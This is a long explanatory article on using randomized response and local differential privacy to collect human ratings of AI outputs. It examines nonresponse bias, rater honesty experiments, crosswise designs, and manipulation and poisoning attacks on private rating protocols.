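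Recent measurements of rater agreement vary widely with the task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judging whether an AI response broke a stated rule agreed in 88.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two AI-written arguments was more persuasive. People who had passed two attention checks agreed only 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar chance-corrected measure, was 0.118. That 56% would result if raters reported their preferences without error but split 33 to 67 on every pair of arguments, or if they all shared the same preference but misreported it a third of the time.

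Nine people scored 300 AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. They placed the responses in nearly the same order, mostly with similar spacing, but the correlation does not measure how often two of them would choose the same answer from a close pair.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* is more informative because it measured agreement both within and between raters. Raters gave stable judgments when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Between raters, however, alpha was only 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.606 for similarity of form. Careless mistakes probably don't explain this pattern. Raters may want different things or interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the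 example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question doesn't reveal such differences, because each rater applies their own interpretation consistently.

Some raters have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. One person had given a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. Among 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 57% as cases where the rater had no real opinion and 32% as opinions made up on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, not how common such ratings are overall. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could say that two answers were about the same, and did so in 148 of 821 ratings (18%). If they had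 been forced to choose between A and B, their answers in those cases would have been close to guesses.

If a fifth of the raters guess and the rest never err, the share of B answers before randomization is 0.1 + 0.8π. A 10% error rate for everyone would give the same share, so the correction still works if π means the preference rate among raters who have a preference. But estimating the error rate e from repeated questions would give too low a value. Only the guessers contradict themselves, and they do so half the time, so 10% of repeats disagree and the formula gives e = 5.3%. With a true rate of 30%, the corrected estimate would then be 32%. Giving raters a "no preference" button would work better than any correction formula.

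### What the coin cannot do about silence

Now suppose that every rater who answers is accurate and follows the coin, but that only half of those who prefer A and a quarter of those who prefer B answer. That leaves 3,500 raters who prefer A and 750 who prefer B. After the coin flips, the collector receives about 1,438 Bs out of 4,250 messages, or 33.8%, and the estimator returns 17.6%. This is the correct rate among the raters who answered, but the method cannot correct for the answers that were withheld.

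In general, selective response multiplies the odds. If r_A and r_B are the shares of each group who answer, the odds of B among those who answer are

(r_B/r_A) × π/(1 − π)

The true odds of 3 to 7 become 3 to 14. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the collector would report a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 20%, well below the true rate of 30%. If everyone answered at the same low rate, the estimate would be noisier but still centred on 30%.

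Rater error and withheld answers can also offset each other. With the same response rates and an error rate e of 15%, the estimator converges to 27.4%, which happens to be close to the true rate. A collector who then measures e and corrects for it gets 17.6%, which is further from the true rate.

Without assumptions about the silent raters, the collector can only work out the lowest and highest possible rates of preference for B. Raters who answered and prefer B make up 7.5% of the whole group (0.176 × 0.425), and silent raters make up 57.5%. If all the silent raters prefer A, the true rate is 7.5%, and if they all prefer B, it is 65%. A larger sample or less noise from the coin would not narrow this range, because its width equals the share who did not answer. Sampling and the coin add about one point of uncertainty at each end.

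If fear of being linked to B is the only reason response rates differ, raters who prefer B are no more likely to answer than those who prefer A. The lower limit on the true rate then rises to 17.6%, while the upper limit stays at 65%.

### How few users leave feedback

Ordinary users rarely rate AI outputs. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. A sample of 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. The researchers attribute this to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Without assumptions about the unrated turns, the share of satisfactory turns could fall anywhere in a range 99.4 percentage points wide.

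In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found even fewer ratings in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times, or in 0.16% of sessions. In the same sessions, the researchers flagged 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 explicit complaints. A repeated question doesn't necessarily mean the answer was bad, but the complaints alone outnumber the dislikes by about three to one. These users had volunteered to share their logs, so they may not be typical either.

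The few users who leave feedback differ from those who don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that people mostly rate an answer when it delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. It cites one deployed system where 34% of the feedback was positive but an estimated 83% of interactions were satisfactory. If selection explains the whole gap, dissatisfied users must have been more than nine times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied users. The 83% is itself a corrected estimate, so the example only illustrates how large the problem could be.

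Dissatisfaction can also make people stop giving feedback. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some users said they do so if the AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice". A collector therefore cannot be sure of the direction of the bias without checking. All of this evidence concerns satisfaction, so it does not measure how much more often people withhold an answer when they fear being linked to it.

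### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is a follow-up sample. The collector draws 500 of the 5,750 silent raters at random and tries hard to get an answer from each, still using the coin. In the example, 2,250 of the silent raters (39.1%) prefer B. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.425 × 17.6% + 0.575 × 39.1% = 30%, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. If only 60% of the follow-up sample answers, the worst-case range is still 23 points wide, less than half the original width. The follow-up must also avoid frightening people into answering falsely, since a contractor who gets a personal reminder about an unanswered political question may well wonder why it was sent.

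The collector can also randomize the payment for answering. The true preference rate is then the same in both payment groups, apart from sampling error. Suppose the higher offer raises response to 80% among raters who prefer A and 60% among those who prefer B. The worst-case range for the share preferring B in that group is 18% to 44%. The higher offer brings in an extra 31.5% of raters. A third of them prefer B, compared with 17.6% of those who answer for the lower offer, which is evidence that raters who prefer B were holding back. If the raters who are still silent resembled these extra raters, the share preferring B would be 26.7%. This is closer to the true 30% but still too low, because in this example the most reluctant raters are even more likely to prefer B.

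A third approach uses variables that explain who answers. Suppose the raters come from two regions of 5,000 each. In the first, nobody prefers B and 60% answer. In the second, 60% prefer B and 25% answer, whatever their preference. Together they produce the 3,500 and 750 answers of the example. A collector who estimates the rate separately in each region and weights the regions by size gets 30%. But the collector would see the same totals if raters within each region stayed silent because they were afraid to choose B, and then weighting would not remove the bias. If the collector makes no assumption about response within regions, splitting the raters does not narrow the worst-case range.

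Morandi and Viswanathan tested the difference in a simulation. They took AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored for quality, counted 62.5% of them as satisfactory, and grouped them by topic. They then simulated users who rated only some of the answers. When the chance of a rating depended on topic alone, the estimate weighted by topic was off by 0.2 points. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, 26.2% of the raw feedback was positive, and weighting raised this only to 37.9%.

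Morandi and Viswanathan attribute the failure to having more unknowns than observations. Within a topic, the collector observes how many ratings arrive and how many are positive, but there are three unknowns: the share of satisfactory answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. Many combinations fit the data equally well. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore added outside assumptions that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often, with some leeway around both figures. The estimate rose to 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72%. In the simulation where dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the same assumptions caused an error of 12.5 points.

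Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can read response rates off any feedback channel, which seems too optimistic. A dashboard counts thumbs up and thumbs down, and both counts depend on users' willingness to respond as well as on quality. Three thumbs down for every thumbs up could mean a bad product, or a good one whose satisfied users rarely respond. The response rates have to come from another source, such as a follow-up sample. Randomized response does not help, because the coin adds noise to the two counts without providing a third.

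### Making "no answer" a third option

Staying silent can reveal information about a rater's preference. In the example, raters who prefer B stay silent more often, so seeing that a rater stayed silent raises the probability that they prefer B from 30% to 39%. If only raters who prefer B ever stayed silent, a visible silence would reveal their preference with certainty. *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about medical research, where refusing a question may suggest that a patient has a certain disease.

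Their remedy, like the earlier scheme for star ratings, treats "no answer" as one more option to randomize. With A, B and "no answer" at ε = ln 3, the software sends the rater's true input with probability 3/5 and each of the other two with probability 1/5. It therefore reports some B choices as "no answer" and some non-answers as B. This works only if the software sends a message for everyone who was shown the pair. The collector can still tell when someone never opens the task or blocks the message.

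The 10,000 raters would produce these messages on average:

| Rater's input | Number of raters | Messages received | Share recovered by the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 3,400 | 35% |
| B | 750 | 2,300 | 7.5% |
| No answer | 5,750 | 4,300 | 57.5% |

For each row, the collector takes the share of messages, subtracts 1/5 and divides by 2/5. It learns that 57.5% of raters withheld their answer, but not which ones. The collector therefore cannot withhold the fee from contractors who skipped a question. A rater who would otherwise lie to avoid a visible refusal can withhold the answer more safely.

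The collector does not learn what the silent raters prefer. The rate among those who gave an answer is still 7.5/42.5, or 17.6%, and the worst-case range still runs from 7.5% to 65%. The collector also estimates the 17.6% less precisely, with a standard error of 2.3 points instead of the 1.5 it would have if it could see who stayed silent.

When very few people respond, randomizing silence requires more users than most collectors can reach. Suppose 1% of users leave a rating and 30% of those prefer B. If silence is visible, the collector can estimate that 30% with a standard error of five points from about 38,000 users, of whom 384 respond. If it also randomizes silence at ε = ln 3, it needs about 2.7 million users, because nearly all the "A" and "B" messages now come from people who left no rating. Sun, Dong and colleagues had the same problem with crowdsourcing data in which the average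 worker had skipped more than 99% of the tasks. They proposed having each worker's device predict the missing answers from the ones the worker gave, then send noisy versions of the predictions. In their tests, this recovered the correct answers to tasks much more accurately. But the method relies on the answers people give being a guide to the ones they withhold, which is doubtful when people withhold answers because of their content.

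Existing methods require an input, so a participant who finds the privacy protection too weak may make one up. *BiSample* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2020) lets that person enter a null value instead. For a choice between A and B, the software picks one of two questions at random, "Is your answer A?" or "Is your answer B?", and sends a randomized yes or no. For a rater who withholds, the true answer to both questions is no. The two shares of yes messages therefore add up to less than they would if everyone had chosen A or B, and the shortfall gives an estimate of how many withheld. The method also handles numerical ratings, which the three-option coin does not do directly. For an A/B choice at ε = ln 3, it is less precise than the coin, with a standard error for the share withheld of 1.9 points against 1.2 in the example. Its estimate of the average rating likewise covers only people who supplied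 a real value.

The BiSample simulations also show why more noise can give a better estimate. Each simulated participant had a limit on ε, and gave a true value only if the collector's ε was below it. Raising ε reduced the noise from the coin but exceeded more participants' limits. If a method forced those participants to enter something, the error from their false inputs could eventually outweigh the gain in precision. Estimating what share of people withhold at a given ε could help a collector find a level of privacy that people accept. The researchers had to invent the distribution of limits because they knew of no study that had measured it.

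## What distrustful people do when asked to use randomized response

Warner left it to experiments to show whether people answer honestly when randomization protects them. Most experiments since then have randomly assigned people to answer a sensitive question either directly or through a randomizing device. If the estimated rate of, say, drug use is higher in the group that used the device, researchers usually conclude that this group was more honest, because people rarely confess to things they haven't done. Survey researchers call this the *more-is-better* assumption.

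By that standard, the method's early record was good. In 2005, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled 32 studies, most of which had used face-to-face interviews or paper questionnaires. According to Höglinger and Jann's *More is not always better*, randomized response gave more valid answers than direct questions on average, though the studies varied widely. But Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found only six published studies on sensitive topics, from 35 years of research, that had checked each person's answer against the truth.

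### Asking people who had been caught

*A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* (van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues) describes interviews held in the second half of 1995 with people whom the authorities in three Dutch cities had caught committing benefit fraud. The interviewers didn't know about the fraud, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out. Since everyone in the group had committed fraud, honest answers should have produced an estimated fraud rate close to 100%.

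Some respondents answered an interviewer directly, and others typed their answers into a computer. A third group used forced response with two dice. They said "yes" if the dice added up to 2, 3 or 4, said "no" if they added up to 11 or 12, and otherwise told the truth. The remaining respondents drew one card from a stack that was 80% red and another from a stack that was 20% red. They named the colour of the first card if they had committed fraud and the colour of the second if they hadn't, so they never had to say "yes".

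Both randomized designs did much better than the other two methods, but the share admitting fraud was still far below 100%. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann, 2014) reports that 75% of the fraudsters denied it in the face-to-face interviews. The target of 100% may be slightly too strict, since officials counted reporting a new job late as fraud and some respondents may not have.

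Randomized response can produce a higher estimate than direct questioning even when people don't answer honestly. If every fraudster had picked an answer at random, the dice method would have estimated fraud at 44% and the card method at 50%, both well above the 25% who admitted fraud to an interviewer.

### The fear of an innocent "yes"

In 1982, Edgell, Himmelfarb and Duchan rigged a randomizing device to see whether people would follow its instructions. *Pouring water into wine* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2019) reports that between 4% and 26% of respondents ignored the instruction to give an answer that seemed embarrassing.

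Disobedience of this kind can push an estimate below zero. In the forced-response design with two coin tosses, the tosses assign a quarter of raters to send "B" whatever they prefer. Suppose that nobody prefers B and that a quarter of those raters send "A" instead. The collector then receives 18.75% "B" responses when it expects at least 25%, and the debiased estimator returns −12.5%. If 30% of raters prefer B and only those who prefer A disobey, at the same rate, the estimate is 21%.

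In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (2018), John, Loewenstein and colleagues used nine experiments to trace low estimates to respondents' fear that, because of the added noise, others will read an innocent answer as an admission. Several of the experiments gave lower estimates than direct questioning, and some gave negative ones. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers described it that way. Confusion about the procedure is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, because a more flattering description doesn't make the instructions easier. A simple change meant to reduce the fear also reduced the problem, especially among respondents with more reason to worry.

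The fear is reasonable. If everyone answers a direct question honestly, the collector has no reason to suspect that a rater who says "A" prefers B. With Warner's coin at p = 0.75, a quarter of the raters who prefer A send "B", and the collector would infer a 56% chance that each of them prefers B. For the rest, the inferred chance is 12.5%. The coin protects the 3,000 raters who prefer B by casting some suspicion on the other 7,000, who gain nothing from it.

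### The crosswise model

The *crosswise model*, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, avoids forced answers. A rater reads two questions together, such as "Do you prefer B?" and "Was your mother born in January or February?", and reports only whether the two answers are the same or different. If a sixth of mothers were born in those months, five-sixths of the raters who prefer B will say "different", and so will one-sixth of those who prefer A. This is Warner's design with p = 5/6. But the rater needs no coin, neither answer looks safer, and nobody has to say anything untrue.

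Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann surveyed 6,037 students at two Swiss universities online about cheating in exams and plagiarism. They compared direct questions with five randomized designs, two of which used the crosswise model. Only the crosswise designs gave higher estimates than the direct questions, and the researchers doubted that higher estimates were enough to show that the answers were more accurate.

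Höglinger and Jann then ran a survey in which they could check answers against actual cheating. In late 2013, they recruited 6,505 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a chance to cheat for a $2 bonus. In one game, the workers privately predicted a die roll and then reported whether they had been right. One in six would be right by luck, so the researchers could work out how many had lied from the number of wins above that rate. In the other game, the workers won if they rolled a six. The software recorded each roll, so the researchers could identify every cheater. Later, the workers had to say whether they had reported their result honestly.

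| | Prediction game | Roll-a-six game |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who actually cheated | about 25% | about 5% |
| Estimate from the direct question | under 5% | about 5% |
| Estimate from the unrelated-question design | under 5% | about 5% |
| Estimate from forced response | under 5% | slightly below zero |
| Estimate from the crosswise model | about 15% | about 13% |

In the prediction game, the crosswise model's estimate of the cheating rate came closest to the truth, but largely because of false positives. It got about 28% of the cheaters to admit what they had done, compared with 10% for the direct question, but it also counted 10.7% of the honest workers as cheaters. Since honest workers outnumbered cheaters by three to one, they contributed about 8 of the 15 percentage points in the estimate and the cheaters only about 7. A researcher who knew the true rate but not who had cheated would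 have chosen the crosswise model, even though it was the worst of the four methods at classifying individuals.

In the roll-a-six game, the crosswise model misclassified 11.9% of honest workers as cheaters, so its estimate of cheating was far too high. About 70% of the cheaters confessed when asked directly, and the randomized designs did no better. Höglinger and Jann suggest that these cheaters realized the software might have recorded their roll, so they saw little point in denying that they had cheated. Randomization may then have given some of them a safe way to lie. This remains a conjecture because the differences between the methods were at most marginally significant.

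Random answers could explain the false positives. If some workers said "same" or "different" without working out which was correct, half of them would count as cheaters on average. If 22% to 24% of workers did this, the false-positive rate would be 11% to 12%. Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion more than carelessness, because honest workers didn't make this mistake when asked directly.

Walzenbach and Hinz found a way to tell whether a method produces more honest answers or random ones without knowing anyone's true answer. They asked residents of Konstanz, Germany, whether they had given blood in the past year, which people may falsely claim to have done. More honest answers should lower the estimated share of donors, while random answers should raise it towards 50%. Of 1,340 respondents, 485 answered directly and 855 through the crosswise model. The estimate was 11.1% from the direct question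 and 18.1% from the crosswise model. If the direct figure were correct, random answers from 18% of the crosswise group would explain the difference.

Random answers distort rare preferences most. If a fifth of raters answer at random, a true rate of 5% produces an estimate of 14%. The collector could easily take the higher figure as proof that raters felt safe enough to be honest.

### When telling the truth pays

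Game theory offers a way to predict who will cooperate. Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, build on a 1993 model by Ljungqvist in which respondents dislike both lying and being under suspicion. Let h be the value that a rater places on telling the truth. Let s be the rater's loss if the collector goes from being certain that they prefer A to being certain that they prefer B. If the loss is proportional to the collector's suspicion, the truth pays as long as

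h ≥ s × (suspicion after the riskier answer − suspicion after the safer answer)

If everyone answers a direct question honestly, the collector can be certain that a rater who answers "B" prefers B and that one who answers "A" does not. A rater who prefers B will then tell the truth only if h is at least as large as s. With Warner's coin at p = 0.75, the collector's suspicion that a rater prefers B is 56% after a "B" and 12.5% after an "A", so h needs to be only 44% of s. At ε = 0.5, h needs to be only 21% of s, but the estimate is much less precise.

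These thresholds apply to a rater who sees the coin flip and then decides what to send. Lying is less useful if software randomizes the answer and sends it automatically. A rater who prefers B but enters "A" reduces the chance of sending "B" from 75% to 25%. That lowers expected suspicion by 22 points, half of the earlier 44, so telling the truth is the better choice if h is at least 22% of s. A rater who prefers A now has no reason to lie, because the honest entry is also the safest. All of this assumes that raters trust the software, which depends on who runs it.

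The thresholds also assume that the collector expects everyone to be honest. Blume and colleagues show that, with the same coin, there can be other stable outcomes in which some people lie and the answers still carry information. So in theory, too, a higher estimate than direct questioning gives does not prove that people answered honestly.

They tested the model with 304 students at the University of Pittsburgh, half playing respondents and half interviewers. In each of 40 rounds, a computer showed the respondent a square or a triangle, with equal probability. The interviewer saw only the respondent's answer to a question and then stated the probability that the shape was a square. The respondent lost play money in proportion to that probability, up to 200 units, and so had a reason to hide a square. Truthful answers earned a bonus of 50 units in some sessions and 25 in others. The play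 money was later converted into dollars.

In the direct version, the question was always "Was TRIANGLE selected?" In the randomized version, the computer asked about the triangle 60% of the time and the square 40% of the time, and only the respondent saw which question it asked. If everyone told the truth, the riskier answer would raise the interviewer's suspicion by 20 points and cost the respondent 40 units. Under the model, complete honesty is therefore possible with a bonus of 50 but not with 25.

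The table gives results from the last 20 rounds. Its bottom two rows are calculated from the published answer frequencies, and the randomized estimates use the debiased estimator.

| | Bonus of 50 | Bonus of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers from respondents with a square, direct | 37% | 19% |
| Truthful answers from respondents with a square, randomized | 89% | 79% |
| Truthful answers from respondents with a triangle, direct | 98% | 98% |
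| Truthful answers from respondents with a triangle, randomized | 90% | 84% |
| Estimated share of squares, direct (true share 50%) | about 20% | about 10% |
| Estimated share of squares, randomized (true share 50%) | about 8% | about −30% |

Randomization made respondents with something to hide far more honest, as Warner had hoped, but it made the estimate worse. One reason is that the 40/60 split hides each answer so well that the estimator multiplies any error in the share of "yes" answers by five. At p = 0.75, it would only double the error. The other reason is that the lies tended to be false "yes" answers. The triangle question came up more often, so a "no" was slightly more suspicious than a "yes", and respondents with either shape avoided saying "no". When the question was about the square, respondents with a triangle should have said "no", but only 78% did with the higher bonus and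 63% with the lower one. Blume and colleagues see this as the same self-protection by innocent people that John and colleagues describe.

Blume and colleagues measured success by how much an answer reduced the interviewer's uncertainty about the shape. Randomization did worse on this measure too, contrary to their prediction. That alone shouldn't count heavily against the method, because a collector is supposed to learn little about any one person. The error in the estimated share is more damaging. A collector who chooses very strong privacy needs almost perfect compliance, because the formula magnifies the effect of any noncompliance.

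### Whether people trust the mathematics

The coin's actual protection determines how precise the estimate is, but people decide whether to cooperate based on how protected they feel. Quatember (2018) draws this distinction in *A discussion of the two different aspects of privacy protection*. Some designs take advantage of the gap. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate how often dice will force their answer, and so feel safer than they are. Relying on that mistake may help in an ordinary survey, but it is risky with people who already distrust the collector, because if they find out, they will have good reason to distrust the next promise too.

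People can also follow the instructions without being convinced by them. De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics*, recruited 272 people through acquaintances and Facebook for an online survey about unethical behaviour at work. Most respondents were highly educated, and all used online dice. On a six-point scale, they rated the clarity of the instructions 5.4 for forced response and 4.7 for the unrelated-question design. De Schrijver describes their trust as low, which seems a little harsh given that their confidence that the answers were secret averaged 4.8, though many said the procedure felt more like a game than real research. About a fifth dropped out during the randomized questions. The survey had no group that answered directly, so it can't show whether the dice caused them to leave.

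In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, Bullek, Garboski and colleagues let people choose their own level of noise. Their 228 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, imagined that Facebook would publish their answers to questions about drugs, sex and infidelity. They tried three virtual spinners, which required a truthful answer 40%, 60% or 80% of the time (ε of about 0.85, 1.4 and 2.2) and otherwise forced a "yes" or "no" with equal probability. For a final, highly sensitive question, more than three-quarters of participants chose the most private spinner, but the least private one was more than twice as popular as the middle one. Several people who chose the least private spinner saw forced answers as lies and said they didn't want to lie. A dislike of lying makes people cooperate in the economic model, but with forced response it can make them reject the protection or disobey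 the instructions.

Bullek and colleagues measured participants' comfort and choices, but not whether they obeyed the spinner. Ko, Viswanathan and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Spinner-based Randomized-Response Differential Privacy Communication* (2023) by giving participants a fictional history of drug use, so the researchers knew the true answers. Only 13 of the 20 participants who used a spinner followed it correctly. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Another 20 read that software would add the noise for them, and 20 more received no protection. The three groups didn't differ significantly in trust, comfort or honesty, though a study of 60 people could detect only large differences. One participant in the software group objected, "Just being told that it exists doesn't mean it will work".

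A better explanation may help. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a health app requesting their personal data. Some read about local privacy and others about *central* differential privacy, where the company receives the true data and adds noise only to published results. Local privacy protects people better from the company, but when the descriptions focused on definitions, 50% of participants were willing to share their data under it, compared with 54% under central privacy. A description that stressed how the noise worked led more people to keep sensitive data on the phone, perhaps because the word "local" misled them.

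The order reversed when the description stated whether users would have to trust the company, with participants refusing to share 10.9% of items under local privacy and 13.6% under central privacy. The difference is small, and Xiong and colleagues had excluded people who failed a comprehension check twice, so the general public may respond even less to such a description. Willingness to share data in an imaginary app also does not show that people would enter true data in a real one.

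*Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion in a survey of 698 people about sharing medical records. It tested labels, modelled on food labels, that list who could learn a patient's history, such as a hacker, an employee, or the police with a court order. The labels were a promising way to give people accurate expectations. An explanation of the process wasn't enough on its own, but adding a short one to the label increased trust.

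The label for local privacy says that none of these people could learn the patient's exact history. This is close to the truth at the small ε that Smart and colleagues assume. A collector that uses ε = ln 3 for a political preference should be more careful, because an employee who sees a "B" still can't be certain of the rater's preference but has more reason to suspect it than before. An honest label would state how much seeing the "B" increases that suspicion.

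### What carries over to ratings of AI outputs

No published trial appears to have tested randomized response with real raters of AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from the Mechanical Turk workers in Höglinger and Jann's survey, who also do small paid tasks online under an account. They had little to fear, because the survey was anonymous and the researchers promised that their answers wouldn't affect their pay. Even so, no randomized design got more than about 28% of the cheaters in the prediction game to confess. A contractor who could lose an account has a stronger reason to lie, but a preference for answer B may be easier to admit than cheating because it isn't wrong.

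The raters who prefer A matter more than this literature's usual focus on guilty respondents would suggest. The example has 7,000 of them, and under a manual coin they must sometimes send the answer they don't want linked to them. A collector could reduce their fear by presenting both answers as respectable, since John and colleagues found that a change in framing removed the problem. That would be harder if the rater's employer made one of the two outputs being compared.

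Automatic flipping suits rating work better than any manual design. Few contractors would toss a coin for each of several hundred pairs, and even with one question, the small spinner study found many errors. When software does the flipping, raters only choose A or B, so confusion over the instructions can't produce the kind of false positives seen in the crosswise model. Raters also can't refuse to give a forced "B". They can still enter a false preference or skip the pair, and they have to trust that the software adds the promised noise. Ko and colleagues found no sign that people trusted automatic noise more than a spinner, or more than no protection at all.

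Randomization also adds noise for no benefit when a question turns out not to be sensitive. In the roll-a-six game, the direct question already gave the correct rate, and none of the randomized designs improved on it. Collectors should therefore have some evidence that raters are hiding their preferences before they randomize every comparison. A small trial could assign raters at random to direct or randomized ratings of the same political pair, but a higher rate for B in the randomized group wouldn't be enough to show that the randomization had worked.

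The collector would also need to check compliance, which it could do by including pairs where A is known to be the right answer and having raters use the same coin. If raters comply, the estimated rate for B should be near zero, with a standard error of about 2.7 points for 1,000 raters at p = 0.75. Random answers from a fifth of the raters would raise the estimate to about 10%, and refusals to send "B" under a manual coin would push it below zero. Such pairs can't measure fear, because raters don't mind being linked to a wrong answer on a factual question. To measure fear, researchers could use the Pittsburgh design, assigning each rater a preference and deducting money whenever the collector suspects the preference that the rater is supposed to hide.

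## False answers and raters who ignore the coin

A rater who prefers B can hide it in two ways. They can enter A and then follow the coin's result, which is a *false input*, or they can send A regardless of the result, which is an *ignored coin*. These may feel like the same small lie to the rater, but the damage to the estimate from an ignored coin grows as privacy gets stronger, while the damage from a false input doesn't.

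### Lying before the coin and after it

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 raters choose A out of caution, whatever they prefer. Among them, 300 prefer B, the same 30% share as in the whole group, and p is 0.75.

If the 1,000 enter A and then follow the coin, only the 300 who prefer B are lying. Each of them now sends "B" a quarter of the time instead of three-quarters, so the collector receives 150 fewer Bs. The debiased estimator doubles that loss, and the estimate falls by three points to 27%. The estimate would be 27% at any ε, because the estimator recovers the share of raters who entered B, which is now 2,700 in 10,000.

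If the 1,000 ignore the coin, all of them distort the result. By following instructions they would have sent 400 Bs: 225 from those who prefer B, and 175 from those who prefer A and whose answers the coin would have flipped. Without those 400 messages the estimate falls by eight points to 22%. In general, when a share θ of raters always send A, the estimate falls by

θλ/(2p − 1)

where λ is the share of Bs that the collector would have received if everyone had complied.

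| ε | p | Estimate after 10% false input | Estimate when 10% ignore the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 27% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 27% | 25.4% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 0.75 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 27% | 11.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 27% | −68% |

Treating the estimate as an average score shows why. At p = 0.75, every "B" scores 1.5 and every "A" scores −0.5. A compliant rater who prefers B averages 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and a compliant rater who prefers A averages 0. Someone who always sends A scores −0.5, which subtracts half a person from the estimated number of raters who prefer B. Raters in this group would average 0.3 if they all complied, so each evader lowers the total by 0.8 on average. At ε = 0.5, the scores for "B" and "A" are 2.54 and −1.54, and each evader lowers the total by 1.84, or 2.3 times as much.

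Raters who ignore the coin can also raise the estimate. If the 1,000 always sent B, the estimate would be 42%, compared with 37% if they entered B and obeyed the coin.

This is a further argument for letting software do the flipping, because the error is then no larger than the share of raters who lie. (The order matters in the same way when a developer trains a reward model on the ratings.)

### Why no other private design avoids the problem

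Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that for a yes/no question, neither a cleverer design nor a more robust formula can limit the harm. Their result covers every *non-interactive* local protocol, in which each person sends one message and the collector doesn't adapt its questions to earlier messages. If m of n people send whatever messages they like, they can add an error of order m/(εn). They could shift the result by at most m/n if they only lied about their inputs.

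The proof has two steps. First, an attack on Warner's coin works against every ε-private design for a yes/no answer, because all the others amount to the coin plus scrambling. Second, a simple attack on the coin is to choose m people at random and have them all send the same answer.

In a group of 10,000 evenly split between A and B, 1,000 raters carry out this attack by always sending B. The other 9,000 send about 4,500 Bs, so the collector receives about 5,500. At p = 0.75, an honest group in which 60% prefer B would also send about 5,500. No formula can reliably tell the two groups apart, because their data look nearly the same. At ε = 0.5, the evenly split group would look like an honest group in which 70% prefer B.

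The theorem's constants are weak. It applies to groups of at least 931 people, of whom at most one in eight manipulate their messages, and it guarantees an error of the stated size with a probability of only 1 in 78. The way the error grows still applies in practice. Ordinary noise from the coin is of order 1/(ε√n), so the error from manipulation becomes comparable to it once m reaches about √n, or 100 raters in 10,000. The attackers in the proof coordinate, but frightened raters who all regard A as safe have the same effect without coordinating.

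False answers can distort the estimates more when raters have more options. On a five-point scale at ε = ln 3, a message of "5" adds three people to the estimated number who gave a 5 and subtracts half a person from each of the other four ratings. With two options and the same ε, a message adds only one and a half people to the estimate for the option it reports. Cheu and colleagues show that the total manipulation error across d options grows by a further factor of about √d.

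Anyone who can open accounts can exploit this deliberately. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied an attacker who adds fake users to push chosen items up a ranking. When 5% of users were fake, the attacker got ten randomly chosen items into the estimated top 15 on all three of their datasets. They cite prices of 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a public chatbot are more exposed to this attack than ratings by contractors who have passed an identity check. If 500 fake accounts join the 10,000 raters and always send B, the estimate rises from 30% to 35.7% at ε = ln 3 and to 40.7% at ε = 0.5, compared with 33.3% in a direct poll.

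The defences that Cao and colleagues tested worked only in some cases. One looks for statistical patterns in fake users' messages, which can help when each message is a long string of bits. When raters choose between A and B, each message is a single letter, so there is almost nothing to search. In *LDPRecover*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2024) instead try to subtract the false messages from the totals. They use the protocol to calculate the sum of the false frequencies across all options. With Warner's coin, that sum is always 1, whether the evaders send A, B or a mixture, so it doesn't show which way they have pushed the estimate.

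Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing use of the coin. A device can prove that it is running unaltered software, or a cryptographic protocol can force each message to follow the right probabilities. With either measure, raters can no longer ignore the coin, but they can still enter a false preference because no device can check what they prefer.

### When a direct question is less biased

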